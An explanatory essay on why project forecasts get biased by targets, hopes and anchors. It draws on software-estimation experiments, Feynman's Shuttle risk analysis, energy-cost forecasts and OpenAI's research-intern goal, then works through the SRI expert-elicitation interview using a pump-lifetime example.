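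Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) then had participants write pessimistic accounts of how a task might go, but these had no effect on their predictions of how long they would take. Participants found the pessimistic accounts less plausible than the optimistic ones. However, they did consider pessimistic accounts when predicting how long someone else would take, which makes it unlikely that they were simply unable to imagine delays.

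Software developers may have the same habit. According to Aranda, the software engineer Tom DeMarco believes that professionals normally use "estimate" to mean the most optimistic prediction that could still come true. By that definition, an estimate of six months means only that six months is possible, and a client who reads it as the likely duration has misunderstood it.

Jørgensen, in *Contrasting Ideal and Realistic Conditions*, suggests that developers may assume ideal conditions without noticing when they estimate the most likely effort. He proposes asking them to estimate the effort first under ideal conditions and then under realistic ones. After saying that a task would take 100 hours if nothing went wrong, few people would want to say that it will take 100 hours in practice. A developer who answers 150 to the second question, but would have answered 100 if asked only for the most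 likely effort, would have been estimating the ideal case.

The form of the question can also make people more optimistic. Instead of asking how long a project will take, a manager may ask how much of it the team can finish by Friday. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that IT professionals with 20 hours available thought they could complete about 20% of a project, which implies 100 hours for the whole project. Those with 100 hours available thought they could complete 50%, which implies 200 hours. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik attribute the effect to anchoring, because the question supplies a number. Many project managers probably first hear of a deadline through a similar question, such as "Can you have it ready by June?"

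### Does wanting an outcome make it seem more likely?

A project manager usually hopes to meet the target, while a developer has no personal reason to hope that a stranger's guess is right. Psychologists call the effect of hopes on expectations the desirability bias. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the research, focusing more on how and when the bias appears than on whether it exists.

The size of the shift depends heavily on what people are asked to state. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2009) separates predicting what will happen from judging how likely it is, and proposes that people can be realistic about the probability and still guess in the direction they prefer. For example, a sponsor who thinks a redesign has an even chance of working may predict that it will work, because the evidence favours neither answer. Most of the earlier evidence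 for the bias came from experiments in which people guessed whether the next card would be a winning one, a kind of guess that preferences can easily influence.

If Windschitl and colleagues are right, asking for probabilities should remove some wishful thinking. A manager who has to name a single date can pick the most welcome of several plausible ones, which is harder to do when giving the probability of finishing by June.

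Money can affect numerical forecasts. Mayraz (2013) paid people according to the future price of a financial asset, with some gaining from a high price and others from a low one. He also paid them for accurate predictions. Someone who gained from a high price therefore had a reason to predict a low one, because the accuracy payment would act as insurance if the price fell. Yet the people who gained from high prices predicted higher prices than those who gained from low ones, and a large bonus for accuracy didn't reduce the difference.

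Nobody in this experiment had a superior to please or a plan to defend, so the bias appears to be sincere. The result also suggests that a manager whose bonus depends on the June launch may give a biased forecast even when paid well for accuracy. However, managers can work harder to meet the date, whereas the participants could not affect the price, so some of the managers' added optimism may be justified.

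### Hoped-for effects in drug trials

Statisticians at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline describe something close to management bias in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017). In 2015 and 2016 the company used elicitation for more than 30 studies, asking experts to give a probability distribution for a drug's true effect. The statisticians found that, without careful guidance, experts may give the effect they want to observe instead of the one they believe is true. They mention early trials in particular, where there are few data or none.

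The GSK report describes practitioners' experience rather than an experiment. GSK did not compare experts who hoped for a large effect with equally knowledgeable experts who had nothing at stake, so nobody can calculate from the report how far hope shifted the distributions. But the statisticians were in the room when the experts explained their reasoning, so their account deserves more weight than a guess based on the numbers alone.

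The experts often had something to hope for. Many worked on the project or treated patients who needed a new drug, and project teams used the distributions to estimate a trial's chance of success when they asked GSK's investment boards for money. As an illustration, suppose that a trial will succeed with probability 0.8 if the drug works as hoped and 0.05 if it does not work. Experts who believe that the drug has a 40% chance of working should give the trial a 35% chance:

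$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.35.$$

If they say 80% because they would like to feel that confident about the drug, the trial's apparent chance of success rises to 65%. An investment board might well approve the trial at 65% and reject it at 35%.

Some of the optimism that Dallow and colleagues saw had a technical cause. Standard methods require a distribution with a single hump. An expert may think that a drug could easily have almost no effect but is very unlikely to do harm. A single hump with enough probability near zero tends to put too much probability on harmful effects, so the expert shifts the whole curve towards benefit. Dallow and colleagues often found it better to allow two humps, with one near zero in case the drug does nothing. An analyst who saw only the single-hump curve might conclude that the expert was reporting what they hoped for.

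### Anchoring, a different question or a wish to please

A developer who reads the manager's guess of two months and says six could have reached that estimate in different ways. The developer may have started from two and adjusted too little, taken the guess as a sign that the client wanted a best case, or wanted to give the client good news.

Anchoring has the strongest evidence, because numbers affect people's estimates even when they are irrelevant to the question and matching them would please nobody. In a classic experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people spun a rigged wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Science Norway reports on a doctoral thesis with a similar finding about time estimates, which were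 inaccurate whether the suggested time was too long or too short. People who only wanted to give a customer good news would have no reason to raise their estimates after hearing a high figure.

Aranda also thinks his own result was anchoring. His participants read the manager's remark instead of hearing it, and they had nothing to gain by agreeing, so they were less likely to be trying to please. But some may still have taken the guess as information. People may reasonably assume that a client who mentions 20 months has some grounds for it, even if the client denies this.

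*Software Development Estimation Biases* is the best attempt to separate anchoring from social motives. Jørgensen and Grimstad hired 374 developers from companies in Eastern Europe and Asia. In one task, they asked some developers whether they had written more or fewer than 1 line of code per hour in their last project, and asked others the same question about 200 lines. The developers then estimated the actual figure. The median was 15 lines in the low group and 100 in the high group. In another task, everyone estimated the work needed for the same addition to a football club's ticket system. The median was 85 hours among those who read that it was a "minor extension" and 107 among those who read that it was "new functionality".

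The developers also completed a questionnaire about how much they valued relationships and harmony with others. The numbers shifted the estimates of high and low scorers by the same amount, 85 lines per hour. But the wording affected only the high scorers, whose median estimates were 70 hours for the "minor extension" and 100 for the "new functionality". The low scorers' median was 120 hours for both. This suggests that a number can bias anyone, but a hint about what the client wants mainly affects people who care about getting on with others.

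Jørgensen and Grimstad didn't assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the high scorers could explain the result. Scores differed between countries, for example. High scorers may also have been looking for information in the client's choice of words rather than trying to please the client. A better test would vary who sees the estimate. If developers estimated 70 hours when answering the client and 100 when answering a researcher confidentially, the wish to please would be the obvious explanation.

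A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. An anchored developer needs to make the estimate before hearing the client's guess, and a promise of confidentiality won't help. A developer who has assumed ideal conditions needs a clearer question, such as Jørgensen's request for two estimates, and hiding the client's guess wouldn't correct that error. A developer who wants to please the client may already have a good forecast and only need a safe way to give it.

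None of the developers in these experiments had promised to meet the number they saw, whereas a project manager often has and may have helped to choose it. This could make the target shift the manager's estimate much more, and it rules out the simplest remedy, which is to hide the target from the estimator. The manager could instead ask an engineer who has never heard the figure of 1,200 hours to make the estimate from the drawings and test results, without seeing the contract.

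## Do people who build a technology forecast it worse than outsiders?

Sometimes they do, but outsiders' forecasts aren't reliably better. NASA's managers put the Space Shuttle's risk of failure about a thousand times too low, which is consistent with management bias. Specialists in wind power and batteries have made the opposite mistake, expecting costs to fall more slowly than they did. Experiments can show that hearing a client's guess shifts people's estimates, but finding out whether builders are less accurate than outsiders requires evidence from real projects.

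### Estimates of the Shuttle's risk

The Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the accident commission's report, compared estimates of the risk within NASA. Working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

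The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two vehicles with their crews, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the chance of a loss is *p* on every flight, the probability of at least two losses in 135 flights is

$$1 - (1-p)^{135} - 135\,p\,(1-p)^{134}.$$

This probability is 39% if *p* is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and about one in a million if *p* is 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated. Bad luck is therefore not a plausible explanation for the gap between the managers' figure and the record. The engineers' figure fits the record well, but so would many others, because a 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

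Feynman did his interviews after the accident, which may have made the engineers gloomier, but the managers had seen the accident too. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, made an estimate that hardly depended on Challenger. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24. This is a forecast from a reference class, a group of similar past cases. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, since many of the failures came from early design errors. With special care over parts and inspection, he thought NASA might get the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two such rockets as boosters, which doubled the risk.

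The engineers and the managers both worked on the Shuttle, so the gap between their estimates doesn't show whether insiders forecast worse than outsiders. Estimates for the Shuttle's main engines are more useful because they came from people who were involved with the engines to different degrees.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
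| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers were over 30 times as optimistic as NASA's engineers, and the outsider was the most pessimistic. Feynman's reasoning put him closer to the pessimists. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that at least one new surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the problems that engineers knew about but had not solved.

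The outsider may have overestimated the risk. Neither of the two Shuttle losses began in the main engines. If the engines had a 2 in 100 chance of destroying the Shuttle on each flight, NASA would have had only a 7% chance of flying 135 times without losing a Shuttle that way. At the Marshall engineers' estimate of 1 in 300, the chance would have been 64%. However, NASA improved the engines after 1986, so the later flights are an imperfect test of estimates made about the earlier ones.

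### Was the managers' figure a forecast or a requirement?

In a 1985 document, NASA officials argued that Ullian's statistics came from unmanned rockets, whereas the Shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The word "necessarily" suggests that the officials were reasoning from who would be on board. That determines how safe the boosters needed to be. It is also some evidence of how safe they were, because engineers take more care when lives depend on their work. But the extra care would have had to cut a mature rocket's failure rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000, a factor of 2,000, and Feynman doubted that it could achieve a factor of 20.

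However, the officials presented their number as a description of the Shuttle and cited a history of success to support it. The document supplied data for a safety analysis of launches that would carry a plutonium power source. Anyone doing that analysis needed to know how likely an accident was, regardless of what NASA required.

Feynman offered two explanations. Managers may have exaggerated to assure the government of success and keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Management bias differs slightly from both, since it would mean that the managers never separated the requirement from the forecast. As I read it, the 1985 wording fits management bias best, but a sentence in an official document is weak evidence of what anyone was thinking.

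A target can also distort a forecast indirectly, by changing the standard a part has to meet. NASA originally let engineers certify an engine for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice that long without failing. Then turbine blades in a fuel pump cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA limited all such blades to 1,375 seconds, which dropped the factor of two and set the limit at a time when a blade had already cracked. Feynman noted that it was important to keep the number high, because Challenger was due to fly with an engine very close to the limit. Engineers could then have honestly told a manager that the blades were within limits, even though the original safety margin was gone.

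Something similar happened with the rubber seals in the booster joints, whose failure destroyed Challenger. The design allowed for no erosion, but when hot gas eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which one had failed in a test, officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the seals to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which has no safety factor even though it is still standing.

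Feynman found none of this in the Shuttle's flight software. An independent group tested each release as a hostile customer would, and the developers treated any error it found as very serious. The programmers were as close to their product as the engine builders were to theirs, so closeness to the product alone can't explain the managers' mistake.

### Who expects nuclear power to be expensive?

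Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, found that experts from the nuclear industry expected reactors to be more expensive than academics did, the opposite of what we would expect if having a stake in a technology made people optimistic. They combined three elicitations, covering 67 experts in total, from groups at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon University and the Italian research institute FEEM. Each expert gave a median and an 80% interval for the cost of building various types of reactor in 2030, excluding interest during construction. The answers assumed stated levels of public research spending, so the experts did not have to guess future government budgets.

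Anadón and colleagues found that industry experts' median cost estimates were about 37% higher than academics', and public sector experts' about 15% higher, after allowing for research spending, reactor type and region. Where an academic expected $4,000 per kilowatt, someone in industry would typically have said about $5,500. The paper reports the gaps as about 32% and 14%, but these are differences in logarithms, which slightly understate the percentage differences.

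Anadón and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about labour, materials, licensing and permits, which academics can more easily overlook. American experts expected costs about 22% lower than European experts did, and they suggest this may be because Europeans had built reactors more recently and seen them go over budget. In both comparisons, the group with more recent or direct experience of construction was more pessimistic.

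The industry experts were more pessimistic than the academics but about equally confident, since employer made no clear difference to the width of their ranges. However, the 393 estimates in the main analysis came from only 67 people, so they contain less independent information than 393 estimates from different people would. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016) also found, in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, that some of these effects depend on the technology. For solar panels, for example, employer made no clear difference to the central estimates.

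Nobody knows yet which group was right about reactors, because the forecasts are for 2030. Industry experts might be realistic, or they might be forecasting cautiously to leave themselves a margin.

### Costs that fell faster than experts expected

For other energy technologies, the outcomes are in. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past forecasts for six technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from simple models that extend past trends. One type of model, based on Moore's law, has costs falling by a fixed percentage each year. Another, based on Wright's law, has them falling by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

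$$C(x) = C_0 \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here *C* is the cost once the industry has made *x* units in total, and *C*₀ is the cost when it had made *x*₀. Each doubling of total production cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*). *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* puts that fraction at 28% for battery packs, so a pack that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour would cost about $27 after four doublings.

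The models' medians were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and the models' ranges contained it much more often, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*. The experts' ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower than the models', as one would expect if the experts were overconfident. But both the experts and the models underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, which one would not expect from management bias.

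Batteries are an extreme case. About 1,100 expert forecasts, gathered for research on electric trucks, put the price at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024.

Wind specialists made a similar mistake in 2015, when they forecast the lifetime cost of a unit of wind electricity. They gave a median figure and a low figure, and thought there was only a 10% chance that the cost would fall below the low one. In the five years to 2019, the cost of onshore wind fell by 28 to 36%, more than the typical specialist's low figure implied. The cost of offshore wind also fell below the low figure. The specialists had correctly named bigger turbines as the main source of savings, but turbines grew faster than they expected. Interest rates and steel prices, which the interviewers had asked them to ignore, explain only a little of the gap.

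Wind specialists' accuracy had no detectable relationship with the type of organisation they worked for. The more accurate specialists had forecast lower costs and given wider ranges. The lower forecasts are weak evidence of skill, because costs fell so far in this period that almost any optimist would have scored well.

These results count against the idea that people are generally too optimistic about the technology they work on. They count less against management bias, which requires a goal that the forecaster intends to meet. A manager can intend a pump to last 1,200 hours, but no wind engineer sets out to deliver the global average cost of wind power, so many of these experts may have had no target to repeat as a forecast.

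Experts' reputations may even have made them pessimistic. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs over ten years, although the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. An expert who thinks such a fall is possible may leave it out of the range to sound sensible. This resembles expert bias, because the expert's standing distorts the answer, but it moves the distribution towards the conventional view as well as narrowing it.

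The type of technology also matters. Manufacturers get a lot of practice making batteries and solar panels because they produce huge numbers of them, while a company may build only a few large reactors in a decade. Meng and colleagues found that the models' cost forecasts for 2030 were lower for the more modular technologies, which consist of many small identical units, and higher for the less modular ones. Someone who learned about costs from large construction projects could therefore be wrong to expect the same overruns in a battery factory.

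Some of the pessimism might also be chance. Unbiased forecasters would be too pessimistic about at least five of six unrelated technologies 11% of the time. These six were related, since government policy and market pressure pushed down several costs at once. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions that it covers one particular period and a set of correlated technologies. However, *Clean technology cost projections*, from 2025, reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries, and chance becomes a weaker explanation the longer the error lasts.

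Experts may find it hard to turn what they know about a technology into a price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customising they need. The researchers then used the ratings to predict how fast costs would fall. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, 83 to 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. They ran this check after the costs were known, which is a less demanding test than a real forecast.

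### AI specialists and skilled generalists

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides the best comparison so far for AI. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and had incentives both to be accurate and to argue persuasively. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate on them overall.

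Specialists therefore forecast neither clearly better nor clearly worse than generalists. But the overall result combines four subjects, so AI specialists could still have done better or worse than the generalists. Specialists in AI risk also differ from people who build AI systems. They have no launch date to defend, and may expect rapid progress for reasons unrelated to selling a product.

The participants also tried to persuade one another, which may have brought the groups' forecasts closer together. More of the questions will resolve in 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers should help show whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over five to eight years.

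### OpenAI's automated research intern

The dates that AI companies announce are one source of forecasts by people who build the systems. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company planned to have, by September 2026, AI research interns that could meaningfully speed up its researchers' work and, by March 2028, a fully automated AI researcher (OpenAI, 2025). He described these as internal goals and said that the dates might be "quite wrong". The chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had missed goals "miserably" before, but that an intern-level assistant by September 2026 was "plausible".

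This wording was more careful than that of a manager who gives the contract date as the likely one. But nobody could score it as a forecast, because someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance and someone who thinks it has an 80% chance could both call it plausible. Pachocki also said he believed the intern was "actually quite close", which sounds more like a prediction than a goal.

Management bias is normally the speaker's error, but Altman and Pachocki mostly described goals, which journalists often reported as forecasts. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, put "will have" in the headline, although the article said that OpenAI was "tracking toward" the goals. The Information called Pachocki's statement a "very specific prediction". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* treated it as a claim that the general public would get a research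 intern in 2026, which neither speaker had said. By July 2026, The Information was reporting that Altman had "believed" OpenAI would have the system by September.

OpenAI met the goal on time. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 6 September 2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. The agents' success rates had generally risen since January, but people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Such help is consistent with the definition, and human interns need it too. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had already said in July that he would choose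 the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

This success is hard to use in judging OpenAI as a forecaster. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The October 2025 description was looser than the September definition but more demanding in one respect, since Altman had also written of an intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, which the September definition did not mention. In 2025, even a clairvoyant would have had to ask what counted as a research intern before saying whether OpenAI would have one by the following September.

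One success is also weak evidence that OpenAI will meet its next goal. Suppose an analyst thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be a company that meets 80% of its dated goals or one that meets 40%. After one success, the analyst should give the 80% rate a probability of 67%. The goals that Altman said OpenAI had missed should count too, but a company's internal goals are usually private, so outsiders can't tell how many there were. The goal for March 2028 is a better test because it is public, especially if OpenAI says in advance how it will judge success.

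### Knowledge, choice and control

Insiders have a stake in the result, but they also usually know more than outsiders. As with reputation, comparing the two groups' accuracy shows only the net effect of these differences. For example, the nuclear industry's experts might have been somewhat biased towards low costs and still have given higher estimates than academics because they knew what permits cost.

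Comparing people with similar knowledge but different stakes would help answer this question. The engineers at Rocketdyne and Marshall come closest to such a comparison. Both groups knew the Shuttle's engines well, but only Rocketdyne's engineers were judging their own company's product. Their estimate was much more optimistic than Marshall's, as would be expected if their stake biased them. But Feynman spoke to both groups informally, and they may have meant different things by "failure".

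People also choose what to work on, and this can make insiders optimistic even without any target or pressure. Suppose a new pump design has a 30% chance of success. Many engineers study the plans, and their honest estimates follow a normal distribution centred on 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If only those who give the design more than a 40% chance join the project, the team's average estimate will be about 45%, compared with 27% among everyone else. Assigning engineers to projects at random would avoid this bias, but few engineers would accept that for long.

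Insiders can also change the outcome. OpenAI could give its research intern project more staff and computing power as September approached, while a superforecaster could not affect the result. When insiders act on a warning, it can be hard to tell whether the warning was right. A company that replaces a pump's seal early may never learn whether the seal would have failed. If NASA had stopped flights in 1985 to redesign the booster seals, people might now remember the engineers as too cautious.

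## What can an interviewer do about the two biases?

An interviewer can often get an expert to give a wider range, and some trials suggest that this improves calibration. It is less clear whether an interview can stop people from giving a target as their forecast, because researchers have studied that problem much less.

The SRI interview, which Staël von Holstein and Matheson divide into five phases, aims to address both biases. The interviewer first introduces the task and brings out any rewards that might distort the expert's answer ("motivating"). The interviewer then defines the quantity ("structuring"), draws out what the expert knows about it ("conditioning"), turns that knowledge into probabilities ("encoding"), and checks that the expert believes the result ("verifying"). Interviews usually last 30 to 90 minutes, and in about half of them the preparation takes longer than the encoding.

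Suppose an interviewer asks the engineer who leads the project how long the pump will last, and the engineer says "1,200 hours, give or take 50". That answer is the contract target with a very narrow range, so the engineer may have both biases. The evidence supports an 80% interval of 800 to 1,200 hours, but the interviewer doesn't know that.

### Motivating: rewards and reputation

The interviewer starts by asking what the engineer stands to gain or lose from the answer. The engineer says that an earlier forecast ended up in a contract and then in a performance review. The interviewer replies that a probability distribution is not a commitment, since it allows for many different lifetimes. Staël von Holstein and Matheson suggest adding that nobody will use the answer to measure the expert's performance, and asking the decision-maker to confirm this if necessary. An engineer whose forecast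 has been used this way before has good reason to want that confirmation, because the interviewer can't control what the boss does with the distribution.

The interviewer and the engineer then discuss what the engineer can't control, such as how the client's operators treat the pump. People admit uncertainty about a result more easily when nobody will hold them responsible for all of it. The interviewer also takes detailed notes, which other people may read later. Staël von Holstein and Matheson think this encourages experts to present balanced arguments, but it could also make a nervous engineer repeat the official position.

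To counter expert bias, the interviewer explains that nobody expects an exact prediction and that leading experts can give wide ranges. Staël von Holstein and Matheson give the example of a pilot estimating how far from base a plane can operate. The pilot is an expert, but is unlikely to give a narrow range of estimates after considering speed, altitude and wind. The example helps because it makes a wide range look like a sign of expertise.

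If there is time, the engineer also answers calibration questions to which the interviewer already knows the answers. Staël von Holstein and Matheson allow general-knowledge questions, such as how many cars were registered in the United States in 1977, because the aim is to practise expressing uncertainty. If five of the engineer's ten 80% intervals miss the true value, the engineer has evidence of their own overconfidence, which is harder to dismiss than a general warning about it.

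However, O'Hagan (2019) points out in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that people who write such questions may unconsciously choose quantities with surprising values. Even a well-calibrated engineer would then miss the true value too often, and might learn to be too cautious. Randomly chosen questions about older pumps would avoid this problem and be closer to the real task.

The engineer now says "1,200 hours, give or take 150". The range is wider, but it is still centred on the target.

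### Structuring: what counts as the lifetime?

The question "How long will the pump last?" fails the clairvoyant test because a clairvoyant would have to ask which pump, where it will run and what counts as failure. The interviewer and the engineer therefore define the quantity as the number of hours that one pump, picked at random from the first hundred the client installs, will run before its flow falls below 90% of the rated value.

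It matters that the definition refers to one pump. Suppose the engineer's uncertainty about the average lifetime of the design has a standard deviation of 100 hours, and individual pumps vary around that average with a standard deviation of 120 hours. For a single pump, the two combine to give

$$\sqrt{100^2 + 120^2} \approx 156 \text{ hours},$$

which implies an 80% interval of 800 to 1,200 hours if the centre is 1,000. For the average of all hundred pumps, the interval would be only about 870 to 1,130. An engineer who gave the narrower range might seem overconfident but simply have been thinking of the average.

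An exact definition also helps against management bias. It makes clear that the expert should estimate what the hour meter on a real pump will show, not repeat the 1,200 hours that the pump is supposed to last.

The engineer hasn't yet decided between the standard seal and a harder, more expensive one. The SRI method elicits probabilities only for things the expert doesn't control, so the interviewer asks for a separate forecast for each seal. The engineer can then say that the pump will probably miss its target with the standard seal, without seeming to give up on the project. The rest of this example uses the standard seal.

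The interviewer can also ask for separate forecasts for decisions that other people make, such as whether the sponsor funds a redesign, but these need more care. In an appendix to the manual, Kahneman and Tversky warn that people who imagine an event tend to consider only its direct effects. For example, an engineer who is asked to assume that the client cuts the inspection budget will allow for missed inspections, but may overlook that the client could be short of money and so could also run its pumps harder. They recommend asking why the event might happen before asking for a forecast that assumes it.

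The interviewer then asks for a list of outside events that could upset the plan. The engineer mentions worn bearings and a faulty batch of seals, then stops. The interviewer keeps asking, because "when people say they have considered everything they could think of, they usually haven't". The engineer adds gritty water, operators who run the pump dry and a supplier that changes its rubber. Unlikely events like these are harder to ignore once they are listed.

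The interviewer also asks what the engineer has assumed. The engineer had been assuming clean water, but the client needs a forecast for all its sites, so the engineer agrees to allow for grit.

### Conditioning: earlier pumps

Experts tend to rely on the details of the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. The interviewer therefore asks the engineer for a reference class. The engineer chooses the company's earlier pumps, which lasted 80% of their specified lifetimes on average and ranged from 60 to 110%. Percentages make pumps of different sizes comparable. For a pump with a target of 1,200 hours, the average would be 960 hours and the range 720 to 1,320.

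The interviewer now asks for a quick estimate for the new pump. The engineer says 1,100 hours, because the design has fewer moving parts. The weight this impression deserves depends on how well engineers can tell good designs from bad ones at this stage. Staël von Holstein and Matheson suggest asking how often the expert could pick the better of two similar projects. The engineer thinks it would be seven times out of ten.

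This answer can be turned into a correction. If impressions and results follow a joint normal distribution, an expert who picks the better project with probability *p* has impressions whose correlation with the results is

$$\rho = \sin\!\left(\pi\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right) = \sin(0.2\pi) \approx 0.59.$$

If the impressions also vary as much as the results do, the best estimate is 59% of the way from the class average to the engineer's impression:

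$$960 + 0.59 \times (1{,}100 - 960) \approx 1{,}040 \text{ hours}.$$

Staël von Holstein and Matheson's interviewer explains that under uncertainty "things are rarely as good as one hopes nor as bad as one fears", then lets the expert adjust the estimate without a formula. In one of their examples, similar machines average 150 hours between failures, and an expert who first estimated 250 settles on 200. That would be the right correction for someone who could pick the better of two machines two times in three.

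Reference classes seem the most promising remedy for management bias. The earlier pumps had targets too, so their record shows how far the company's targets can be trusted, whatever the engineer feels about this one. But an expert can choose a flattering class, for instance by saying "that was a different seal" to exclude a pump that failed early. A very new system may have no obvious class. In that case, Staël von Holstein and Matheson ask what a competent colleague would guess without the detailed information. This check is weaker because the colleague may have heard the target.

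The interviewer should also ask where the estimate came from. In another of their examples, an expert estimates a manufacturing cost of $3,000 after deciding that management's target of $2,500 is unrealistic. The interviewer warns that people who start from a target usually stay too close to it, and asks what other numbers come to mind. The expert remembers that the previous model cost $3,700 and the one before it nearly $4,500.

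### Explaining a failure that has not happened

Before asking for any probabilities, the interviewer asks the engineer what pump lifetime would be surprisingly short. The engineer says 850 hours. The interviewer then says, "Imagine that it is three years from now, and the pump failed at 700 hours. What happened?" The engineer answers that the supplier changed the rubber in the seal, and that a crew skipped the inspection that would have revealed the wear.

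Staël von Holstein and Matheson find that people can explain a result quite easily once someone tells them to assume it has happened. The explanation brings out knowledge the engineer had but wasn't using. When the interviewer now asks for the chance of a lifetime below 850 hours, the engineer says one in six, so that result wouldn't be very surprising after all.

The interviewer also asks for a story about a very long lifetime, because a vivid account of failure on its own could make the engineer too pessimistic. People often judge how likely an event is by how coherent the story about it is.

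The interviewer asks for the extremes before the middle so that the expert doesn't anchor them on a best guess. The SRI interview doesn't follow this rule strictly, because the comparison with earlier pumps has already produced a central estimate. Kahneman and Tversky suggest instead that the expert give the extremes first. An interviewer who is more worried about getting a narrow range than about getting a target might prefer that order.

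### Encoding: bets against a wheel

The main tool for eliciting probabilities is a spinning wheel with an orange sector and a blue one, which the interviewer can resize. The interviewer asks whether the engineer would rather win $100 if the pump fails within 900 hours or if the wheel stops on orange. The engineer bets on the pump failing when 5% of the wheel is orange, but prefers the wheel when 60% is. After a few more adjustments, the engineer can't choose between the bets at 25%, so that is the engineer's probability that the pump will fail within 900 hours.

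The interviewer does the same for other lifetimes, in no particular order, and plots the answers where the engineer can't see them, because an engineer who saw the plot might try to make the points fit a smooth curve.

The engineer may not like betting against the pump. Staël von Holstein and Matheson print a sample interview, closely based on a real one, in which a marketing specialist also objects to betting on low sales. The interviewer asks the specialist to imagine having been promoted to another part of the company and only watching what happens. This is a clever way to separate a forecast from a promise, but it may work less well because the specialist knows the promotion is imaginary.

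The plot can also reveal a target's influence. The engineer first gave the pump a 25% chance of lasting more than 1,200 hours, but later gave it only a 17% chance of lasting more than 1,150. These answers can't both be right, because every pump that reaches 1,200 hours has passed 1,150. When the interviewer points this out, the engineer says that the first answer was about what the team was trying to achieve, and lowers it to 10%.

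The interviewer waits until the end to ask for the median, which the engineer puts at 1,000 hours. The interviewer then asks for the quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts, and the engineer gives 950 and 1,050 hours. But the answers from the wheel put a quarter of the probability below 900 hours and a quarter above 1,100. Staël von Holstein and Matheson expect this kind of anchoring on the median. After thinking about the difference, the engineer decides that the wheel answers are better.

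| Lifetime | Chance that the pump fails by then |
|---|---|
| 800 hours | 10% |
| 900 hours | 25% |
| 1,000 hours | 50% |
| 1,100 hours | 75% |
| 1,200 hours | 90% |

### Verifying: does the engineer believe the curve?

The interviewer now draws a curve through the points and explains what it implies. An odd shape can be a sign of management bias. In an example from Staël von Holstein and Matheson, the curve for a new component's average time between failures gave a 17% chance of a value between 105 and 110 hours and no chance of anything above 110, which was the specification. The expert explained that the research aimed at that figure and nobody had an incentive to exceed it, but then allowed a 5% chance of exceeding it.

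Such a cliff might be partly realistic, because a team may stop improving a component once it meets the specification. But few teams could control the result so precisely that it never came out a little higher.

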